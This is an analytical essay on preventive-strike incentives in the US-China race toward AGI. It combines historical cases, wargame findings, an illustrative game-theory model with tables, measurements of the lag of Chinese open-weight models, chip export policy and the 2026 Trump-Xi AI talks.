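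Outside nuclear races, a weaker state has sometimes gone to war because it expected to become weaker still. Japanese naval planners in 1941 thought their fleet was about 70 per cent as strong as the American one and would fall to about 30 per cent by 1944. Japan was far behind in industry but not yet in warships, so it was closer to the earlier example of a level side about to fall behind than to a side already far behind.

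### What the attacks achieved

The attacks on nuclear programmes had different results. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) finds that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a secret and more determined weapons programme. Iraq was still working on it when the Gulf War began. Syria never rebuilt the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Israel did not publicly admit to that attack until 2018, which made it easier for Syria to deny that anything important had happened and to avoid retaliating.

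In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and military commanders, and the United States then bombed three of the most important sites. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and a smaller number at an American base in Qatar. The fighting stopped after twelve days. Early American estimates of how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months, in a leaked assessment, to up to two years, in a later Pentagon estimate.

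After hitting the sites, the United States could not quickly tell how much time it had gained. This would probably be harder with AI, because a rival could keep copies of its models and algorithms anywhere, and its scientists could keep working on other computers.

AGI may also lack the clear warning signs of a bomb programme. A report from CNAS (2026), the think tank where Stokes works, divides the AGI race into four phases, from neither country having AGI to both having it. It cautions that AGI may not emerge at a single moment, or in a way that others can observe. An attack on an AI programme could therefore be even harder to time than one on a nuclear programme, where a weapons test plainly shows that a country has crossed a threshold.

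### What players do in simulated AI races

Simulations can include conditions that have not occurred in history, such as a laggard that expects its rival to build AGI within months. The best-known game of this kind is Intelligence Rising, which a group of academics has been developing since 2019. Players act as government leaders and company executives who decide how to develop and control increasingly powerful AI. The developers based their findings on what facilitators remembered from 43 games over four years.

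According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the developers found that companies generally ended up racing. The companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI.

This is the clearest evidence from a simulation that a laggard might strike. It concerns only a laggard that can see the leader is close to deploying something decisive and thinks it will soon be too late to act.

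Players in the games also spied on each other a great deal, which could help a laggard catch up without fighting. Games often had several winners instead of one. Cooperation was difficult, and governments tended to lag behind the effects of the latest technology.

The developers describe patterns but don't report how often leaders and laggards attacked in comparable situations. If two laggards and two leaders attacked in 43 games, both would count as things that sometimes happen. The game also simulates conditions that resemble a race to advanced AI, so it is better evidence of what players do in a race than of whether countries will enter one. Players may also take military risks that a real government would not, since losing a game has no real consequences for them.

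RAND's Breakwater deals more directly with preventive attack. It is a game for human players, not a model that calculates the chance of war. Players can consider attacking parts of a rival's AI industry with military force, cyberattacks or other hostile measures, either to secure a lead or to keep the rival from reaching AGI first. RAND designed the game to explore when competitors might do this, how their beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

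In April 2026, RAND published initial observations and hypotheses from early plays of the game. They can suggest why a player might attack, but the plays are too few to show whether leaders or laggards attack more often. Another RAND game, Tsunami, covers a wider range of decisions. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes players acting as national leaders who must bring AGI into their economies, armed forces and societies while dealing with other countries.

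RAND's "Day After" exercises asked participants to recommend how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. This matches the RAND study that Clark quotes. Bypassing those procedures is another danger, because they might help stop a government from acting on a mistake.

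Simulations of other crises show how such mistakes can happen. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation between American and Chinese participants that Swaine helped organise. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Schelling's reciprocal fear could start this way even when neither side means to attack. If the leader in an AI race moved its data centres to protected sites, it might alarm its rival in the same way.

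League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, used AI players in a wargame between two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. Tilting the balance in favour of one country did not by itself cause escalation, which is consistent with the view that a gap alone does not start wars. However, AI players may not behave like governments, and a border dispute differs from a race for a new technology.

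League and Dawson also point out that researchers usually play a wargame only a few times and leave many variables uncontrolled. If one game in five ends in war, it is hard to tell whether the gap, the scenario or one impulsive player caused it. Researchers could learn more by replaying the same AI race many times and changing only which side is ahead and whether the gap is growing.

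## Which kinds of race leave the least reason to strike first, and where does the present one fall?

A wide gap that stays wide leaves the least reason to strike first, at least if a small lead in AI strongly affects who wins. The temptation is strongest when one of two evenly matched rivals is about to pull ahead, or when a leader is about to lose its lead. The race between the United States and China seems to lie between these extremes. The best openly available Chinese models are roughly four to seven months behind the best American ones, and tests give conflicting results on whether that gap is growing.

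### Putting numbers on the temptation

The illustration below comes from no published model, and its numbers are assumptions, not estimates. It describes the gap between two rivals with a number, g, which is 0 when they are level. The leader's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−2g)).

This is the curve that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, with a decisiveness of 2. The leader wins 50 per cent of the time at a gap of 0, 88 per cent at a gap of 1 and 98 per cent at a gap of 2. Striking first moves the gap by 0.5 in the attacker's favour.

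If the gap is 1 and the leader strikes first, the gap becomes 1.5 and the leader wins 95 per cent of the time. If the laggard strikes first, the gap becomes 0.5 and the leader wins 73 per cent of the time. Striking first rather than being struck first therefore raises the leader's chance of winning by 22 percentage points, and it raises the laggard's by the same amount, from 5 to 27 per cent. This first-move advantage is 46 points at a gap of 0 and only 4 points at a gap of 2.

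By Fearon's condition, no peaceful deal holds once the first-move advantage times the value of the prize exceeds the two sides' combined losses from war. If those losses total 30, this happens when the prize is worth more than 65 at a gap of 0, 135 at a gap of 1 and about 740 at a gap of 2. A large enough prize therefore makes any race unstable, but it can take a much larger prize to destabilize a lopsided race than a level one.

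### When the gap is about to move

The further behind a laggard already is, the less it loses when the gap widens. When the gap widens by 1, the laggard's chance of winning an ordinary contest, with no surprise attack, falls by 38 percentage points if the rivals were level, by 10 if the gap was already 1, and by 2 if it was already 2.

Such a shift adds to the temptation to strike first. A side that expects to weaken can strike now with the benefit of surprise, or wait and risk being struck once it is weaker. Because of the commitment problem, it cannot count on a generous deal later. If the whole prize is still to be divided after the shift, the weakening side prefers to strike now when

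prize × (chance if it strikes now − chance if its rival strikes later) > 30.

This is the same test as before, but it compares the odds at two different times. If the rising side could hand over part of the prize before the shift, the prize would have to be larger to make war worthwhile.

| Race | Gap now | Gap later | Most tempted side | Gain in odds from striking now | Prize above which no deal holds |
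|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, steady | 0 | 0 | Either | 46 points | 65 |
| Narrow, steady | 1 | 1 | Either | 22 points | 135 |
| Wide, steady | 2 | 2 | Either | 4 points | 740 |
| Level, widening | 0 | 1 | Side about to fall behind | 68 points | 44 |
| Narrow, widening | 1 | 2 | Laggard | 26 points | 114 |
| Wide, widening | 2 | 3 | Laggard | 5 points | 645 |
| Narrow, closing | 1 | 0 | Leader | 68 points | 44 |
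| Wide, closing | 2 | 1 | Leader | 26 points | 114 |

There is most reason to strike first in a level race where one side is about to pull ahead, and in a race where a narrow lead is about to disappear. There is least when one side has a wide lead, but only while that lead lasts. Once it starts to shrink, a prize less than a sixth of the size previously needed is enough to make the leader attack.

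The side about to pull ahead in a level race has no such motive. It wins 73 per cent of the time whether it strikes now or waits and its rival strikes after the gap has widened. But it can see that its rival has a strong reason to attack before then, so it may strike first anyway, out of the reciprocal fear Schelling described.

Even a wide, steady lead may not bring stability in practice. Powell's 1996 result implies that the leader will still be dissatisfied if its share of the benefits is much smaller than its share of the power.

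### Changing the assumptions

The gap looks very important in the table because decisiveness is set at 2, which means a small lead has a large effect on who wins. If decisiveness is 0.5 instead, the first-move advantage is about 12 points at a gap of 0 or 1 and 10 points at a gap of 2. No deal holds once the prize exceeds about 240 at a gap of 0, 255 at a gap of 1 and 305 at a gap of 2, so a steady level race is only slightly more dangerous than a steady lopsided one.

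Whether the gap is growing or shrinking then matters more than its size. With low decisiveness, a laggard two units behind and about to fall a third unit behind would attack for a prize above about 175, while rivals who are level and expect to stay level would attack only for a prize above 240. This reverses the order in the table, where the distant laggard needed a larger prize to attack than level rivals did.

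A laggard with little to lose may strike first even when its chance of winning is small. At a gap of 2, a laggard that strikes first has a 4.7 per cent chance of winning. If it expects the leader to take everything otherwise, and puts the harm from war at 15, it attacks only for a prize above about 315. But a government that already expects ruin may think war would do it almost no extra harm. If it puts the harm at 1, it attacks for a prize of just over 21.

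Such a laggard is easy to appease if it trusts the leader. If the prize is worth 100, attacking is worth 3.7 to the laggard, so a guaranteed share of 4 would keep the peace, but the leader would find it hard to make that guarantee credible.

Strikes on the leader may also become harder as the gap grows, because its better systems defend it. If the effect of the laggard's strike halves with each unit of gap while the leader's strike stays as effective, the prize needed to upset a steady race rises from 135 to about 220 at a gap of 1, and from 740 to about 1,840 at a gap of 2. A wide gap would then be even safer than the table suggests.

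But a leader may be easy to hit if its lead depends on a few enormous data centres. If the laggard's strike could wipe out a lead of 2, a prize of 61 would be enough to upset the peace, about the same as in a level race. The reason to strike first therefore depends on the size of the gap compared with how much of it a strike could remove.

A wide gap could also weaken the protection nuclear weapons provide. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) warns of this and notes that military planners have long considered attacks meant to cripple the other side's nuclear forces. If retaliation raises the combined cost of war to 1,000 when rivals are level, no deal fails until the prize exceeds about 2,160. If a gap of 2 let the leader destroy its rival's weapons and brought that cost back down to 30, a prize of 740 would be enough for a deal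 to fail, making the wide race more dangerous than the level one.

Like Fearon, IAPS doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear power. It also expects that China would probably have time to respond if AI took months or years to become superintelligent. A jump in capability could catch China off guard, but IAPS thinks such a jump would be surprising because progress has been fairly steady so far.

The cost of an attack matters just as much below the nuclear level. The prize needed to upset the peace is proportional to the two sides' combined cost, so if covert sabotage cost them 5 instead of 30 and did as much damage to the rival's programme, every threshold in the table would be a sixth as large. In a narrow, steady race, a prize of 23 would be enough. The illustration therefore gives more reason to worry about covert sabotage than about missiles.

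### How far behind is China?

The most common public measure of the gap compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. In recent tests, the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed models are American, so analysts often use this comparison to estimate the gap between the two countries.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the leading models since January. They were 8 points behind on its general capability index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the lag at three months and about 7 points.

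The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, for its report *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it used fewer simulations.

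The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. On hacking, it found that GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before GLM-5.2. This agrees with AISI's result on the short tasks. But CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

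Newer readings appear in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists its findings by date:

| Tester | When | What it tested | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| CAISI | Model of June 2026 | Overall capability | 6 months |
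| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Only two pairs of estimates come from the same tester using similar methods, and they moved in opposite directions. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag grew from three months to four, while AISI's estimate of the lag on hacking shrank. Over a longer period the lag seems to have shrunk, since AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, said the gap between open and closed models had narrowed over the previous two years. The October 2026 figure seems to show a wider gap than July's, but it comes from a different test and a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3. The evidence fits a roughly steady lag better than a clear trend either way.

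The true gap could be larger. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and finds that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. A four-month lag on a public index might therefore be closer to eight. The article also notes that private tests may overstate the lag, because testers often reach Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may run degraded versions.

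Open-weight models are also an imperfect guide to what each country has. A Chinese company might keep its best model private, which would make China look further behind than it is, but American companies also have unreleased models, which would make the American lead look smaller. Fudenberg and Koh treat this difference between public and internal capability as a central problem for any agreement to slow down. AISI warns that its hacking results are not evidence about other abilities, which would also matter in a contest between states.

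### What four months are worth

A lag in months does not by itself show how much more capable the leader is. If the leader's capability doubles at a steady rate, its advantage is

2^(lag / doubling time).

A four-month lag means the leader is twice as capable as the follower if capability doubles every four months, four times as capable if it doubles every two months, and 26 per cent more capable if it doubles once a year.

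The illustration can use the same scale if each doubling counts as one unit of gap. This is an arbitrary choice, but it shows how the same lag can describe very different races:

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a 4-month lag | Gap in the illustration | Prize above which no deal holds, if the gap is steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 times | 0.33 | 71 |
| 4 months | 2 times | 1 | 135 |
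| 2 months | 4 times | 2 | 740 |

If capability started doubling every two months instead of every four, a race with a constant four-month lag would move from the narrow row to the wide one. The laggard would see itself falling further behind even though it still reached each milestone four months after the leader. With a seven-month lag, the leader's advantage would grow from 3.4 times to 11 times.

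AI hacking ability may already have advanced in jumps. In April 2026, AISI observed some of the largest it has seen, from two closed American models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 matches models from before those jumps, but AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether later open-weight models will make similar jumps. A lag of a few months matters more when it spans such a jump than when it falls in a quiet period.

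With a four-month doubling time, a lag of four to seven months is a gap of 1 to 1.75 doublings, so the present race falls between narrow and wide. The lag looks roughly steady in months, but the gap in capability could be widening. This placement is rough because nobody knows how much each doubling adds to a country's chance of winning, or exactly what winning would mean.

The governments' view of the prize is just as uncertain. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump called superintelligence the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution and said the United States led the world in it. Trump uses the word for AI in general, so he was not necessarily claiming that American companies had built a system far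 beyond human ability. But Beijing could conclude from such language that Washington expects an enormous prize.

### The gap in computing power

Tests of finished models show where the rivals are now. Computing power is a better guide to where they are heading, since companies need large numbers of advanced chips to train and run new models. The United States tries to keep the best of these chips from China, and in November 2026 it acted to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in data centres outside China. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the new rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington went further.

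Chinese companies rely on data centres abroad, which suggests that they cannot get enough advanced chips at home. If so, the gap in computing power is probably wider than the gap between models. A laggard can partly make up for having fewer chips through distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This helps it follow closely behind the leader but probably not overtake, because the leader has to build the stronger model first.

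American chip policy is unsettled. Head Topics reports that Trump has put off tougher limits, and that his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was frustrated by delays in restricting some Nvidia chips. Trump also suggested that Washington could let Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips to China once newer designs had overtaken them, perhaps in two or three years. To forecast the gap, Chinese leaders therefore have to guess which side of the American government will prevail.

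### What the talks cover

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. At their September meeting they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

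After the two leaders met on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him and adds that, according to China's state news agency, Xinhua, Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it. These accounts come mostly from officials' remarks, so it is unclear how far either government has committed itself.

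These measures mainly address false alarms. A warning channel could stop a government from mistaking a rival's accident for an attack, and human control of weapons could give officials time to check an AI system's advice. In the illustration, they make it less likely that either side wrongly expects to be struck. They do not change the gap, the prize or the effect of a strike, so a government that correctly foresees a damaging shift has nearly as much reason to strike first as before.

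The reported agreements include neither a limit on the speed of AI development nor a promise to leave each other's AI programmes alone, which *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed any global regulation that would "control or stifle" the technology. Xi had said in Shanghai in July that AI development should not be a solo performance by one country. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the dispute over chips remained unresolved and that the leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

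### Widening, closing or holding the gap

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants to extend the US lead to gain more time and leverage to manage the risks of AI systems that do AI research. It recommends tightening controls on chipmaking machines, closing loopholes in chip controls, and helping companies guard against distillation by rivals.

If the present race is narrow and a small lead matters a great deal, the illustration supports this advice. While the gap widens from 1 to 2, the laggard attacks if the prize exceeds 114, slightly less than the 135 needed in a steady race. Once the gap settles at 2, it attacks only if the prize exceeds 740. The extra danger from widening the gap is therefore small and temporary.

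In the illustration, pulling ahead looks like a poor strategy when decisiveness is low. The prize needed to upset the peace falls from about 255 to 140 while the gap widens, then rises only to about 305, so the leader takes on more risk during the change for very little extra safety afterwards. Pulling ahead also looks worse if the race is closer to level than the tests suggest, because level rivals about to separate are in the most dangerous row of the table.

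Closing the gap shifts the temptation to strike first to the leader. A leader whose advantage shrinks from 1 to 0 against its will has as much reason to strike as a level rival about to fall behind. A leader that chooses to share its technology or slow down has less drastic ways to reverse course than an attack, such as withholding its next discovery or speeding up again. But a later government might see the shrinking lead as a mistake to correct quickly. Stafford and Trager's bargain, in which the leader shares older discoveries, avoids this by keeping the gap constant, though it works only at a moderate gap. Trump's suggestion of selling China Blackwell chips once they are outdated would have a similar effect if China could not use them to catch up.

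Slowing down at the frontier would also close the gap at first. In the cooperative strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, the leader pauses until either safety research or the laggard catches up. They find that this cooperation is easier to sustain when safety research is faster and firms are more patient. Even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms, an all-out race is still possible, because each firm may expect the other to keep going. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists have signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. Tools that let each side see the other's progress would matter most when the laggard catches up and the leader has to decide whether to trust it.

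Hendrycks and colleagues would instead hold the gap steady through the threat of sabotage, which they consider relatively easy to carry out. That ease makes the threat credible, but it also makes striking first more attractive, unless the victim can still retaliate. In the illustration, if a strike moved the gap by 1 instead of 0.5, the prize needed to upset a steady race would fall from 65 to 39 at a gap of 0, from 135 to 62 at a gap of 1, and from 740 to 257 at a gap of 2.

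### Riding out the race

In their AGI Rideout strategy (RAND, April 2026), Frelinger and Mueller argue that the United States should give priority to avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and keep as many options open as possible for the world that follows. The strategy does not try to win the race or slow it down. They take inspiration from the changes that made the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union more stable.

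In the illustration, the first part of the strategy, making the AI industry more resilient, reduces how far a strike moves the gap. The second part, countermeasures against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, reduces decisiveness, because a lead in AI is less help in winning a war against a well-defended opponent.

| Change, if it applies to both sides | Level, steady | Narrow, steady | Level, about to widen |
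|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 135 | 44 |
| A strike moves the gap by 0.25 instead of 0.5 | 122 | 280 | 55 |
| Decisiveness is 0.5 instead of 2 | 240 | 255 | 124 |
| Both | 480 | 510 | 164 |

The figures are the prizes above which no deal holds. Halving the effect of a strike nearly doubles the prize needed to upset a level, steady race, but raises it by only a quarter if one side is about to take a lasting lead. A government that fears a lasting shift still has a reason to attack, even if attacking would gain it little time. Countermeasures help in both cases because they make the shift less harmful. Resilience to strikes therefore does more against preemptive strikes than preventive ones, and countermeasures are the more important protection against a laggard that expects to lose for good.

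The strategy works less well if only the leader adopts it. At a gap of 1, the prize needed to upset the peace rises from 135 to about 220 if only the leader halves the effect of its rival's strike, compared with 280 if both sides do. The leader would be harder to attack, but the laggard would know that it was still vulnerable. If the laggard thought the leader's countermeasures could weaken its retaliation, it might also fear that the leader was preparing to attack. American missile defences raised a similar concern in Russia, which responded by developing new weapons.

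The Rideout strategy raises the threshold in every column, so it would help whether Chinese models are four months behind or eight. Unlike export controls, it does not require Washington to judge correctly whether the race is close or lopsided. It would also help if the gap turned out to be widening, although less than in a steady race. Its main weakness is that it does not change the pace of development, so companies and governments would face the same pressure to cut corners on safety.
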